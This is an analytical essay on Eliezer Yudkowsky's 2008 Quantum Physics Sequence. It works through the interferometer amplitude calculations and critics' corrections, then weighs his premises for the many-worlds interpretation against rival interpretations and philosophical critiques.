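# Yudkowsky's Quantum Physics Sequence and Many-Worlds as a Rationalist Marker

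## The 2008 posts and the quantum mechanics they teach

Quantum mechanics is the theory that physicists use to predict how light, electrons and atoms behave. Its predictions have held up for a century, yet physicists still disagree about what it describes because of a problem with measurement. Left alone, a quantum system evolves smoothly, in a way that seems to involve many possibilities at once, but anyone who measures it finds a single result. Some interpretations add a process called collapse, which removes every possibility except one. The many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, leaves out collapse and holds that every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of reality.

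In the spring of 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher with no qualifications in physics, began writing about this dispute on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. He published several dozen posts in about two months, often one a day. He argued that many-worlds is plainly correct, and that physicists' failure to agree on it shows a flaw in ordinary scientific method. The posts later moved to LessWrong, the forum that grew out of the blog, where readers know them as the Quantum Physics Sequence.

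### How the Sequence is built, and why he wrote it

The series began on 9 April 2008. In June Yudkowsky laid out its structure in a guide, *The Quantum Physics Sequence* (2008), after readers complained that they could not direct anyone to the posts without a table of contents. The first part, some two dozen posts on basic quantum mechanics, runs from single photons to entangled pairs. Nine posts on many-worlds follow. Eight more cover "timeless physics", the physicist Julian Barbour's idea that the fundamental equations may need no time variable. Yudkowsky warned that these posts went beyond what standard physics has established. In the last part, on rationality and science, he asks how physicists could have missed an answer that he considered clear-cut.

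He also warned at the outset that the series takes a strictly realist view, on which the equations describe something real. He held back the rival views until later because he blamed students' confusion on meeting them early, so a newcomer learns the physics and one side of the philosophy together.

Yudkowsky planned to turn the series into e-books. A shortened version came out in 2015 as part of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the collected edition of his essays. Its LessWrong page, *Quantum Physics and Many Worlds*, presents the controversy as a "proving ground" for ideas from earlier essays, such as Occam's razor and the difference between a map and the territory it depicts.

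Several readers, including Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, asked why a blog about bias should spend two months on physics. Yudkowsky answered in *The Dilemma* (2008) that he had more than one reason, and he returned to the question on 4 June in a post called "Why Quantum?". LessWrong volunteers wrote in their rerun of that post that quantum mechanics and its misinterpretation best illustrate many of the morals he wanted to draw.

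According to the guide, one of those morals was that uncertainty is in the mind, not in the thing it is uncertain about. Another was that physics is never weird in itself, even if people find it so. A third was that personal identity cannot depend on keeping the same atoms, since there is no such thing as "the same atom". The most ambitious was that scientific method and Bayesian reasoning (weighing hypotheses by exact probabilities) sometimes give different answers, and many-worlds was the worked example. Yudkowsky also complained that physicists who rejected many-worlds were making "specific errors of probability theory", a line that a reader quotes in the comments on "Why Quantum?". Another commenter there suspected that he also wanted readers he had persuaded about many-worlds and identity to take his word on contrarian claims he had not argued at such length.

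Yudkowsky also aimed simply to teach the physics. In *An Intuitive Explanation of Quantum Mechanics*, a shorter reading list for students, he wrote that complicated mathematics may be difficult but is "never, ever allowed to be confusing", and he promised to go as far as he could using only algebra. This met a need for at least one trained reader. Aspden (2021), in *Yudkowsky on Physics*, recalls taking university courses in quantum mechanics and solving all the exam questions while the theory made no sense to him as an account of the world. The complaint is common among people who have learned the subject by calculating.

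### One photon, two half-silvered mirrors

*Configurations and Amplitude* (Yudkowsky, 2008), at the start of the series, describes a single experiment that illustrates most of the basic ideas. A source fires photons, the smallest units of light, one at a time at a half-silvered mirror, A, which reflects half of the light and lets the other half through. The reflected path leads to an ordinary mirror, B, and the transmitted path to another, C. Both paths meet at a second half-silvered mirror, D, with a detector on each side, E and F. Physicists call this arrangement a Mach–Zehnder interferometer.

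When the paths are of equal length, every photon lands at F and none at E. If photons were little balls that bounced or passed at random, each detector would instead click about half the time.

Quantum theory gets this result by attaching a complex number, called the amplitude, to each possible configuration of the system, such as "a photon on its way from A to B". A complex number has the form a + b*i*, where *i* is the square root of −1. You can picture it as an arrow on a flat page, and multiplying it by *i* rotates the arrow a quarter turn. The wavefunction assigns an amplitude to every possible configuration.

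The standard rule for a half-silvered mirror, in its simplest symmetrical version, multiplies the photon's amplitude by 1/√2 for the part that goes straight through and by *i*/√2 for the part that turns. A full mirror multiplies the amplitude by *i*. In this example the photon starts with amplitude −1, the value Yudkowsky uses.

Mirror A sends an amplitude of −*i*/√2 towards B and −1/√2 towards C. The photon is now in a superposition, meaning two configurations have non-zero amplitude at once. Under the Born rule, the probability for an amplitude *a* + *bi* is its squared length, *a*² + *b*². Each path has probability 1/2, so a detector on either one would click half the time.

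If nothing interrupts the photon, the full mirrors change the two amplitudes to 1/√2 (from B) and −*i*/√2 (from C), and D splits each of them again. The part from B contributes *i*/2 to E and 1/2 to F, and the part from C contributes −*i*/2 to E and 1/2 to F. Amplitudes add when two routes end in the same configuration, so the total is 0 at E and 1 at F. Squaring these totals gives a probability of 0 at E and 1 at F. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare does the same calculation using a matrix for each half-silvered mirror.

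Adding a sensor to path B that registers a passing photon without stopping it changes the result. A configuration has to describe everything in the system, so "photon at E, sensor fired" and "photon at E, sensor quiet" are different configurations, and their amplitudes no longer add. The four possible outcomes each have an amplitude of length 1/2 and so a probability of 1/4. Detector E, which never clicked without the sensor, now clicks half the time. The photon and sensor have become entangled, which means that neither one's state can be described without mentioning the other. This happens even if nobody reads the sensor. Yudkowsky emphasizes this because early talk of "measurement" led some people to suppose that consciousness caused the effect.

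Atoms behave in the same way. Styer's *Amplitudes* describes a textbook version with magnets in place of mirrors. An atom's chance of reaching a certain output is 1/4 with only one branch open, 1/4 with only the other open, and 0 with both open. When a light reveals which branch each atom takes, half of the atoms reach that output.

Air molecules, stray light and the atoms of the apparatus can have the same effect as a purpose-built sensor. Once a great many of these particles are entangled with the photon, recombining the two parts of the superposition would require reversing every one of those interactions. This entanglement with the surroundings is called decoherence. It follows from the ordinary equations, and physicists accept it whichever interpretation of quantum mechanics they favor.

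The collapse view and many-worlds disagree about what happens when a physicist reads the sensor. On the collapse view, one part of the superposition vanishes at some point and the other grows to full length. Many-worlds applies the same rule to the physicist as to the sensor, which gives a superposition of "photon by B, sensor fired, physicist sees it fired" and "photon by C, sensor quiet, physicist sees it quiet". Each physicist sees a definite result and lives in what is called an Everett branch. Yudkowsky concedes in the guide that if both branches exist, it is unclear why the squared length of an amplitude should behave like a probability. He calls this the last serious mystery in the subject.

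One more experiment shows why he insists on configurations of the whole system instead of individual particles. Two identical photons enter mirror D together, one from each side. They could leave in different directions if both turn, which gives a factor of *i* × *i* = −1, or if both go straight, which gives a factor of 1. These contributions cancel, so the photons always leave in the same direction. But the contributions can cancel only if "photon 1 here, photon 2 there" and "photon 2 here, photon 1 there" are the same configuration. This is the physics behind his claim that no atom has an identity of its own.

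### The missing factor

In *Configurations and Amplitude*, Yudkowsky leaves out the factor of 1/√2 used in the calculation above. At a half-silvered mirror, he multiplies the amplitude by 1 when the photon goes straight and by *i* when it turns. With both paths open, his amplitudes at E are *i* and −*i*, which cancel, and those at F are 1 and 1, which add up to 2. Their squares are in the ratio 0 to 4. He tells readers that only ratios can be measured, so he correctly predicts that every photon goes to F.

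The ratio is right because every route to a detector includes exactly two half-silvered mirrors, so each contribution is too large by the same factor of 2 and the error cancels. If some routes included more of these mirrors than others, the error would not cancel.

The simplest such change is to put a third detector between B and D. A photon that ends there has hit one half-silvered mirror, while a photon that ends at E or F has hit two. The standard rule gives amplitudes of length 1/√2, 1/2 and 1/2 for the new detector, E and F, so the probabilities are 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Yudkowsky's rule gives all three amplitudes length 1, so each detector would receive a third of the photons.

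This example comes from the LessWrong user titotal, a physicist with a doctorate in computational quantum chemistry, who wrote a replacement for the opening posts about sixteen years after they appeared. Another of titotal's examples replaces the full mirror at B with a half-silvered one, so that some photons escape through it. By the standard rule, the part that B reflects towards D has amplitude 1/2, and the part that escapes has amplitude −*i*/2. The total amplitude is 1/2 + 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.854 at F and has magnitude 0.146 at E. Squaring these gives probabilities of 72.9 per cent at F and 2.1 per cent at E, and the remaining 25 per cent of photons are lost.

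Titotal seems to have made a slip in saying that the 2008 rule splits the photons evenly here between one detector and outer space. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a half-silvered mirror reflects as much amplitude as a full one, so F still receives 1 + 1 = 2 and E still receives 0, while −*i* escapes. Squaring these gives 4, 0 and 1, so 80 per cent of photons reach F, none reach E and 20 per cent escape. The rule is closer to the truth than titotal thought, but it is still wrong, and it predicts no photons at E when about one in fifty should arrive there.

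| Set-up | Standard rule | Rule in the 2008 post |
|---|---|---|
| Both paths open | F 100%, E 0% | F 100%, E 0% |
| Third detector between B and D | third detector 50%, E 25%, F 25% | one third each |
| Half-silvered mirror at B | F 72.9%, E 2.1%, escaped 25% | F 80%, E 0%, escaped 20% |

The post itself contains a version of the first failure. Yudkowsky puts a block between B and D and concludes that the two detectors should each go off half the time. That is true only of the photons that get past the block. Each detector receives a quarter of all the photons sent, the same fraction as in Styer's experiment with one branch open.

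### How much the error matters

Readers soon noticed a problem with the amplitude rule. In the comments under *Configurations and Amplitude*, one extends the apparatus, gets nonsense, and works out that amplitudes must be multiplied by 1/√2 whenever they split. Another objects that the blocked-path prediction is wrong because there are three possible endings, not two. A third asks why the block does not absorb the photon a third of the time. This last comment is the most telling because the reader had applied the rule correctly and still got the wrong number, with no way to discover that the block absorbs the photon half the time.

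The best-known attempt to check the physics began in 2012, when a LessWrong reader asked on Physics StackExchange what errors someone would pick up from Yudkowsky's introduction. One answer was that a real half-silvered mirror multiplies the amplitude by −1 on reflection, not by *i*. Back on LessWrong, a commenter with a physics doctorate said this error was even more minor than it seemed, because one can build a device with the phases Yudkowsky gives. The commenter thought it foolish to believe that one had learned quantum mechanics from the posts, but found few things wrong in them. A second physics PhD broadly agreed, and objected mainly to the advocacy of many-worlds.

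Mitchell Porter, a persistent critic who had prompted the StackExchange question, similarly argued in *Debugging the Quantum Physics Sequence* that the Sequence's one big error was claiming that many-worlds is *obviously* correct. A commenter there thought that repairing the physics would miss the point, because the Sequence was meant to show how to reason when experiments cannot settle a question. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky had obscured that lesson by giving at least two thirds of the text to quantum mechanics.

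The physicists were right about the phase factor. Many textbooks use a symmetrical mirror with a factor of *i*, and titotal also treats the choice as minor. But an editor's note in the book version introduces an error. It states that a standard mirror would "multiply by −1 when the photon turns at a right angle", and that the difference does not affect the argument. An ordinary mirror flips the sign only for light that strikes one of its two sides. If every turn multiplies by −1, as the note is worded, the amplitudes at E become 1 and 1, and those at F become −1 and −1. Both detectors then click equally often, and the interference that the post is meant to explain disappears. Yudkowsky's own rule does give the correct result for the basic experiment.

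A later argument under "Why Quantum?" was harsher and less precise. One reader with some graduate coursework in physics declared most of the Sequence wrong. Another replied that many people with graduate training had checked it without finding significant factual errors, and offered to bet that nobody could produce a simple one that had not been addressed. The missing 1/√2 seems to qualify, unless a reader's comment counts as addressing it. The critic instead attacked the posts on timeless physics, arguing that the basic equation has a first derivative in time and a second derivative in space, so the two cannot be treated alike. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the mismatch is a feature of the Schrödinger equation, which describes slow particles, and Dirac's relativistic equation has first derivatives in both. When pressed further, the critic exempted "a few introductory posts",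 which are the ones that contain the faulty rule.

According to titotal, the missing factor is a serious problem because it misleads readers. Each half-silvered mirror in Yudkowsky's scheme doubles the total of the squared amplitudes, as if one photon went in and two came out, so the numbers are no longer amplitudes after the first split. Someone who learns this rule cannot reliably predict anything beyond the examples given, and will struggle with the Born rule, which depends on the size of amplitudes. In titotal's view, the posts contain enough mathematics to intimidate a layman but not enough to be useful.

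The main reply was that Yudkowsky never set out to write a textbook. He did write "I'm not doing a textbook" in a 2008 comment, explaining that he wanted non-physicists to reach the point where they were no longer confused and only the mathematics remained. But he was replying to a suggestion about which quantum state would best illustrate a later topic, and the missing factor had not come up. His defender added that Yudkowsky would surely have got the numbers right on a test, and that some readers had found the flaw themselves, which was good practice. titotal answered that those readers must have learned the correct rule elsewhere, and that a mistake flagged more than ten years earlier should have been fixed.

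Titotal has the better argument about the teaching. Yudkowsky promised readers a grasp of the subject that was basic "but still mathematical", and he could have included the factor of 1/√2 by adding one sentence. Leaving it out does little damage to his larger case, though. The argument for many-worlds relies on amplitudes that add and cancel, and on a law that applies to physicists as well as photons, and neither depends on that factor.

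In July 2026 the LessWrong post and the book version still had the original, uncorrected rule, and the book still had its editor's note. To get the right numbers, a reader of the post has to find the comment, among more than 350, that points to titotal's version.

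## The argument that many-worlds wins, premise by premise

By early May 2008 Yudkowsky had taught the physics and attacked collapse. On 11 May he drew the case together in *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* (2008). His argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The laws that physicists have confirmed for photons and atoms also hold for cats, people and planets.
2. Those laws, with nothing added, produce decohered branches in which different versions of an observer see different results.
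3. A theory's simplicity depends on the length of its laws, not on the number of worlds they generate.
4. Any theory with a single world conflicts with special relativity.
5. So many-worlds "wins outright given our current state of evidence".

Yudkowsky was surer of many-worlds than of the claim that spinning black holes conserve angular momentum, and he thought the debate should have ended fifty years earlier. To justify that much confidence, his premises have to leave the rival interpretations with almost no probability, which is a higher bar than showing that many-worlds is the most likely.

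### One law for photons and people

Nobody can measure the wavefunction of a human being, so the first premise is a generalization from small things to large ones. Yudkowsky concedes that it could fail, because some deviation in the twentieth decimal place might escape notice in atoms and add up to something larger in people. He answers that one could invent zillions of such deviations, and that no evidence points to this one.

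Supporters of collapse argue for it on the grounds that everyone who looks at a cat sees it either alive or dead. The second premise accounts for this observation. Like the physicist who reads the sensor beside the photon's path, an observer who looks at a superposed cat ends up in two versions, one seeing a live cat and the other a dead one. The philosopher of physics David Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, derives this from linearity, the property that each part of a superposition evolves as it would alone. Since the unmodified laws predict that each version sees a single result, seeing one is no evidence for collapse. How *often* people see each result is harder to explain.

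In *Collapse Postulates* (2008), Yudkowsky lists eight ways collapse would be unlike anything else in physics. It would be the only process in quantum mechanics that is non-linear, non-unitary (it fails to preserve total squared amplitude), discontinuous, and non-local in the space of configurations. It would also be the only process in all of physics that is random, acts faster than light, sends many starting states to one end state, and breaks CPT symmetry, a basic symmetry involving charge, mirror reflection and the direction of time.

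The list is good, but it counts some oddities several times. A sudden jump that deletes most of the wavefunction and enlarges the rest is bound to be non-linear, discontinuous and many-to-one. Some collapse models replace the jump with a gradual process. Yudkowsky's own view, many-worlds, keeps one of the oddities because it too needs the squared-magnitude rule, which he calls "the only non-linear rule in all of quantum mechanics" in *The Born Probabilities* (2008).

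He has a stronger case when he says that no collapse theory has experimental support. Wallace says the same eighteen years later, and adds that experiments have ruled out many versions. Wallace also separates two ideas that textbooks treat as one. The first is a harmless shortcut: once branches have decohered, a physicist may drop the ones that don't match the observed result, because they will no longer affect the calculation. The second is collapse as a physical event, which is a new law that in principle gives different predictions.

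### Short laws, many worlds

The most common complaint about many-worlds is that it violates Occam's razor by multiplying entities. In *Decoherence is Simple* (2008), Yudkowsky replies that simplicity must be quantified, and that the best ways of doing so do not count objects.

The main measure of simplicity is Solomonoff induction, which treats every hypothesis as a computer program that predicts data. A program *L* bits long gets a prior probability of 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves it. The memory the program uses while running doesn't affect the prior. Minimum Message Length, a related method, measures how briefly one could describe the data to a friend, including any theory that helps to compress them. On either measure, a short law counts as simple even if it generates countless worlds.

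He also points out that critics once wrongly used Occam's razor against the idea that nebulae were distant galaxies, because it meant so many more stars. Another of his examples is a spaceship that travels so far that the expansion of the universe puts it forever out of reach. If Occam's razor meant counting objects, it would favor the theory that the ship vanishes at that point. But nobody believes this, because making the ship vanish would require an extra law.

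This answers the complaint about too many worlds. LessWrong readers argued for years about whether it also shows that many-worlds is *simpler* than its rivals. Solomonoff induction predicts one observer's stream of data, but a program that only evolves the wavefunction produces every branch at once. To match a particular physicist's records, the program needs more code to find observers in the wavefunction, translate their physical states into data and weight the results by the Born rule. If it has to print one definite stream, it must also pick a branch. Mitchell Porter objected that many-worlds makes predictions only once its supporters have quietly reintroduced collapse as a rule of calculation. A harsher critic argued that bare many-worlds would never be a candidate, because its output does not begin with the observed data.

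Yudkowsky's own lottery example lends this some support. He points out that "my friend wins every time" needs a longer program than "someone wins every time", because it takes extra code to single out the friend. Singling out one observer's branch likewise takes extra code.

Defenders of many-worlds replied that a single-world program must also evolve the wavefunction, find the observers and apply the Born rule. In addition, it must recognize measurements and delete the losing branches. Any random choices take the same number of bits in either program.

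The reply succeeds against collapse as a physical process. The best-known model, GRW (after Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber), adds two new constants of nature, one for how often collapse happens and one for how tightly it confines a particle. The reply seems to fail against collapse as a shortcut. In the version of Solomonoff induction that Yudkowsky describes, a program gives the probability of the next bit of data from the earlier ones. To do this it must keep the part of the wavefunction that fits the observer's past records and ignore the rest, which is Wallace's shortcut. A believer in many-worlds and an agnostic could run exactly the same program. They would disagree about whether the ignored branches exist, and program length cannot settle that, so the case for their existence has to rest on the spaceship argument.

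### What the Born rule earns

Suppose an experiment has two outcomes, A and B, with Born probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. A physicist runs it 300 times and gets A 200 times. The Born rule gives that exact sequence of results a probability of

(2/3)^200 × (1/3)^100 ≈ 2^(−275.5).

If the two branches counted equally, every sequence would have a probability of 2^(−300). Equal weighting therefore fits the data worse by about 24.5 bits, a factor of roughly 24 million.

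The gap grows by about 0.08 bits per trial. Even if stating the Born rule took 1,000 bits of code, the rule would save that many bits after some 12,000 trials. So any program that predicts well will contain it, whichever interpretation its author prefers.

If each trial split the world in two, there would be 2^300 histories after 300 trials, and only about four in a billion would contain 200 or more A's. In nearly all the histories, physicists would conclude that A and B were equally likely. We would still need to explain why our records look like those of the rare exceptions.

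Yudkowsky admits that he cannot explain the Born rule. "I don't know. It's an open problem," he writes in *The Born Probabilities*, and in the later post he allows that a new fundamental law might be involved. That is a large concession from someone who thinks the debate is over, since quantum theory uses the rule to predict how often each result occurs. He would answer that collapse theories do not explain the rule either, and that a puzzle about probability does not support the particular idea that all the other worlds disappear.

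### Mangled worlds and rational bets

His main hope was a proposal by his co-blogger, Robin Hanson. In *When Worlds Collide*, Hanson (2003) set out to derive the Born rule by counting worlds, with no new physics. Decoherence never completely separates branches, so a branch with very little amplitude may be swamped by what leaks in from much larger ones. Hanson suggests that this "mangles" the small branch, so that it can no longer support observers. If the amplitude cut-off for mangling falls in the right place, most surviving observers will remember results that fit the Born rule.

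Yudkowsky liked Hanson's mangled-worlds proposal because it would require no additions to the equations. But someone would have to show from first principles that mangling happens, and that the cut-off lies near the point where half of the total measure is in larger worlds and half in smaller ones. The proposal also seems to predict that we should find ourselves in a world with few past decoherence events, and there is little sign of that. Yudkowsky put its chances below fifty per cent. In a comment under the post, someone who seems to be Hanson put them at a quarter or a third.

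Another commenter objected that there is no definite number of worlds to count. Wallace holds the same view in 2026, arguing that a description with 100 branches at one scale may have 10,000 at a finer one, and that the ratios of branches between outcomes need not stay even roughly the same. If that is right, Hanson's count needs a further rule for what counts as one world.

The physicist David Deutsch took a different approach in 1999, which Wallace later made more rigorous. They define probability by the bets a rational person would accept. Someone who is indifferent between $20 in the branches where a particle's spin is "up" and $10 in every branch treats "up" as having probability 1/2. They use the symmetries of quantum theory and some principles about consistent preferences to argue that only bets that follow the Born rule are rational.

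Yudkowsky was suspicious of this approach. He wrote that even if he didn't care about the worlds in which he lost a quantum lottery, he would still, in some sense, "mostly" wake up having lost. A proof about preferences does not seem to address that fact. *Problems of the Deutsch-Wallace version of Many Worlds* (Porter, 2011) opened a discussion of the same approach and picked out two of its features, that the branches have no definite number and that the probabilities come from an analysis of rational behavior.

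The argument is still unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), which Lev Vaidman revised in June 2026, describes recent work on the Deutsch–Wallace program as a flurry of mostly critical papers. Vaidman, who defends many-worlds, prefers to postulate the probabilities. For example, an experimenter takes a sleeping pill and wakes in room A or room B depending on a quantum result. Before opening their eyes, each version can sensibly wonder which room they are in, and the postulate sets how confident they should be. Sebens and Carroll tried to derive the right degree of confidence from symmetry, but critics have attacked that proof too.

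Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, argue that no approach to probability in many-worlds can work. They compare the branches to a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. The fraction of red marbles is 43 per cent, but there is no *probability* of red until somebody picks one, and in many-worlds nobody picks. They think rational principles cannot supply the probability, because the usual reason to be rational is that it makes success more probable, which already assumes a notion of probability. They also think supporters cannot just add the Born rule as an axiom. Just as a chemist cannot decree that all tables are yellow, supporters cannot decree the properties of branches and observers, because these emerge from the wavefunction.

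Baxter (2026) defends the axiom in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*. If someone deals the four aces to four players, one each, every ace is certain to turn up, yet each player has a one-in-four chance of getting the ace of spades. Probability can likewise apply to which record a future observer will have, even though every record exists somewhere. Baxter admits that the card players are separate people before the deal, whereas the later observers are all continuations of one person, but argues that the probability law does not depend on this difference. Collapse theories also postulate the Born rule, so many-worlds needs no deeper explanation of the rule than they do.

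The two sides seem level here, at least when the rival is textbook collapse. That theory's probabilities attach to "measurements", which are no more fundamental than branches, so the complaint about emergent things applies to it too. (GRW escapes the complaint because its collapses strike individual particles at random, at a fixed rate, whether or not anyone measures them.) But the axiom weakens Yudkowsky's argument. If many-worlds is the wave equation plus a probability rule, it is simpler than its rival only by whatever a physical collapse law would add.

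### Two photons, twenty degrees apart

The fourth premise rests on a pair of entangled photons. You measure one for up-down or left-right polarization. A friend light-years away measures the other with an apparatus turned by 20 degrees. Each of you sees either result half the time, but when you compare notes, your results match only sin² 20°, or about 11.7 per cent, of the time (Yudkowsky printed 11.6).

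The photons could produce that figure by leaving their source with prearranged answers that match 11.7 per cent of the time. But the physicist John Bell showed in 1964 that this explanation conflicts with quantum theory when one compares several angles. Suppose each photon carries a fixed answer for 0, 20 and 40 degrees. Photons of this kind always give opposite results at the same angle, so the second photon's answers must be the reverse of the first's. Your result at 0 and your friend's at 20 then match only when the first photon's own answers for 0 and 20 differ, which must happen in 11.7 per cent of pairs. The same holds for 20 and 40. The first photon's answers for 0 and 40 can differ only if its answers differ between 0 and 20 or between 20 and 40, so they differ in at most 23.4 per cent of pairs. Quantum theory predicts sin² 40°, which is 41.3 per cent, and experiments agree with that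 prediction.

Bell's theorem rules out any local account in which each measurement has one result and the choice of angle is independent of the photons' initial properties. It doesn't rule out many-worlds, because both results occur at each end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that Bell's argument requires single outcomes, though it reports that some Everettians now dispute this. It also reports that entangled objects still cannot be described separately. Avoiding Bell's conclusion is a real advantage for many-worlds, and probably the best part of Yudkowsky's case.

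Yudkowsky overstates the case when he says that a single world would violate special relativity. Nobody can use the photons to send a message. Your friend's chance of getting a given result is 11.7 per cent or 88.3 per cent, depending on which result you get. These average to 50 per cent, which is what your friend would see if you had measured nothing. According to the encyclopedia, there is also no consensus that collapse involves action at a distance.

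Yudkowsky's deeper worry is that if one measurement affects the other, one must come first, but relativity sets no order for events this far apart. He therefore argues that a single-world theory must tacitly assume a universal "now". Roderich Tumulka, a mathematical physicist, had published a collapse model in 2006 that doesn't need one. It adapts GRW so that matter consists of "flashes", the points in space and time where collapses are centered. The model gives probabilities for whole patterns of flashes without specifying which of two distant flashes came first. These probabilities are the same for all observers, however they are moving. The model is still non-local in Bell's sense, as it has to be.

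Tumulka's model is therefore a counterexample to the claim that *any* possible single-world theory breaks relativity, though a limited one, because the 2006 version covers only particles that do not interact with each other. Yudkowsky did allow that his logic might contain a hidden assumption, but he compared that possibility to the Flying Spaghetti Monster. His argument did contain one, because it assumed that a non-local theory must put distant events in a definite time order.

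### The rivals he left out

Porter (2009), in *Why Many-Worlds Is Not The Rationally Favored Interpretation*, objected to Yudkowsky's use of quantum mechanics to illustrate the fallacy of singling out an arbitrary hypothesis. Porter's main criticism, made later, was that the Sequence had reduced the debate to Everett against collapse. Niels Bohr, the supposed father of the collapse view, did not regard wavefunctions as physical things, and several interpretations besides Everett's have no collapse.

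One alternative to many-worlds is pilot-wave theory, which David Bohm developed in 1952. Particles always have definite positions, and the wavefunction guides them. For slow particles, the theory gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, with one world and no randomness in the laws. *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* never mentions it by name. Yudkowsky reportedly objected in comments that it keeps the entire wavefunction and adds particles, with faster-than-light influences between them. The objection is reasonable on his own measure of simplicity, though the added particles determine which outcome is real.

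Yudkowsky replied only briefly to retrocausal views. In John Cramer's transactional interpretation, a source sends a wave forward in time, possible absorbers send waves back, and one of these exchanges becomes the actual event. Such theories can reject Bell's assumption that the photons' starting properties are independent of later measurements. Yudkowsky treats the proposal as a sign of how desperate the single-world position is, and objects that one measurement must still change the other, so one of them has to happen first. But in these theories the influence runs through the photons' shared past, so neither measurement has to come first. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has a better objection, which a reader raised in reply to Porter. Maudlin imagines a detector that swings into a particle's second possible path only if a nearer detector on the first path has detected nothing. Whenever the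 moving detector sends its wave back, it is certain to receive the particle, yet the strength of that wave implies a chance of one half. Porter claimed only that many-worlds had no clear advantage over this kind of theory, not that Cramer was right.

Yudkowsky also dismissed non-realism, calling it a "Get Out of Jail Free card". QBism, the best-developed view of this sort today, holds that a quantum state records an agent's expectations about their own future experiences. On this view, a measurement changes only what you expect, so nothing travels between the photons. Wallace supplies the argument against QBism that Yudkowsky did not. QBists take "observation" as basic, and Wallace argues that they therefore cannot account for concrete predictions, such as the spectrum of hydrogen or the fact that helium-3 becomes superfluid at a lower temperature than helium-4.

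Wallace has a similar objection to the other rivals, pilot-wave and collapse theories. They reproduce quantum mechanics for slow particles without electromagnetic radiation, but most of what physicists predict and test relies on quantum field theory, and nobody has satisfactorily extended either approach to cover it. On this view, many-worlds leads, regardless of the length of its program, because it is the only way to understand the theory physicists actually use.

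This argument is stronger than the one in the Sequence and answers much of Porter's complaint, but it doesn't establish that many-worlds "wins outright". Wallace grants that some versions of Carlo Rovelli's relational interpretation may offer another reading of the same unmodified theory, though one without any description of the world that is independent of perspective. He also leaves open the possibility that new physics could replace quantum mechanics for truly large superpositions. Someone who accepts all of this could reasonably rank many-worlds well ahead of each rival. To be as sure of it as of the conservation of angular momentum, they would also need an agreed account of the Born rule, and Yudkowsky said he did not have one.

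## The claim that good reasoning can overrule the physicists

In *The Dilemma*, Yudkowsky argued that physicists who reject many-worlds were obeying the rules of science, and that the rules were at fault. On his account, scientists accept a new theory when it predicts something the old one doesn't and then passes the test. Many-worlds seems to predict nothing new, so a physicist who follows the rule keeps the older view and waits. Someone who reasons by probability theory doesn't need to wait, because they can compare the two theories as computer programs and believe the shorter one.

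He picked physics for this lesson because he thought it left no doubt about which hypothesis was simplest or what the evidence supported, whereas people can argue about both in medicine or economics. He thought readers would therefore see the two methods give different answers and would have to choose between them.

He also explained that science demands new predictions because it began as a revolt against people who thought they could work out the universe by reasoning alone. The rule stops anyone from adding angels to a theory because angels seem elegant. His example was Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate who proved a theorem about Bayesian reasoning and also helped to test the Torah for hidden prophecies. Yudkowsky doubted that Solomonoff induction would make it safe for Aumann to forget about experiments, and he thought most scientists were less able than Aumann. This is a large concession,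 because an outsider who overrules physicists by argument alone runs the risk that the rule guards against.

### If collapse had come second

Yudkowsky had prepared readers for this claim on 10 May 2008 with *If Many-Worlds Had Come First*, a short story about historical accident. In real life, Bohr didn't take Everett's many-worlds idea seriously, and Everett left academic physics. Most physicists first heard of the idea in 1970, when Bryce DeWitt wrote about it in a magazine. In the story, physicists have believed in many worlds ever since they discovered entanglement. A young man called Huve Erett then proposes that all but one part of the wavefunction vanishes whenever somebody makes a measurement. Biels Nohr asks what counts as a measurement, so Erett changes his rule to "when a superposition gets too large", perhaps at 50 microns. When a student reports that someone has just verified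 superposition at 50 microns, Erett changes the threshold to "whichever level".

The story is a good test for status quo bias. Anyone who would laugh at Erett should not treat collapse as the default just because Bohr's generation thought of it first. The story is weaker as support for many-worlds, because Erett proposes collapse as a physical event, while many physicists use the word for a step in a calculation. One commenter pointed out that other interpretations, including Rovelli's relational view, also use decoherence, so the physicists on that other Earth might have started with one of those. Another asked whether collapse would look better if decoherence alone clearly gave the wrong probabilities. Yudkowsky said no, because a hundred better new laws would deserve attention first.

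### Pigliucci's six theses

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, read three of the posts in 2010 and complained that he could find no sustained argument in them. So he reconstructed one and answered it point by point in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science* (Pigliucci, 2010).

| What he took Yudkowsky to claim | His reply |
|---|---|
| The order in which scientists arrive at theories matters. | Probably true in the short term, but it should not matter in the long term. |
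| Many-worlds wins on non-empirical grounds, such as simplicity. | This still needs a detailed argument, and even a convincing one would not settle the matter. |
| Bayes' theorem agrees with choosing on those grounds. | This misunderstands Bayesianism, science or both. |
| Most scientists insist that evidence must settle the choice. | Trivially true, and most philosophers of science would agree with them. |
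| Most scientists therefore go against Bayesianism. | False, because Bayesianism does not recommend the non-empirical path. |
| The non-empirical path is better, and science should change. | Science is a search for empirical confirmation, and simplicity and beauty have often favored the wrong theory. |

Pigliucci says that he gave the posts about an hour and stopped following their links to earlier ones. Those earlier posts contain the detailed case for simplicity that he says is missing. His more interesting claim is that Bayesian reasoning can't settle this dispute at all, because the data favor neither side. Bayes' theorem can be written as a rule about odds:

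odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence under many-worlds ÷ its probability under collapse)

If both theories make the same predictions, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't change the odds. But the odds need not start out even. A commenter under Pigliucci's post offered to invent five rivals to any scientific theory, all with identical predictions, and pointed out that probability theory does not treat such rivals as equally likely. If collapse took 20 more bits of code than many-worlds, Solomonoff induction would favor many-worlds by 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one, both before and after the evidence.

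Other commenters replied that scientists already reason like this. Suppose someone proposes that humans evolved from apes until God gave them undetectable souls, and a few years later someone else proposes the same history without the souls. Nobody would stick with the souls just because that theory came first and the newer one predicts nothing new. A reader of *The Dilemma* made the same point about Copernicus, whose system at first explained the data no better than Ptolemy's but appealed to people because it was simpler.

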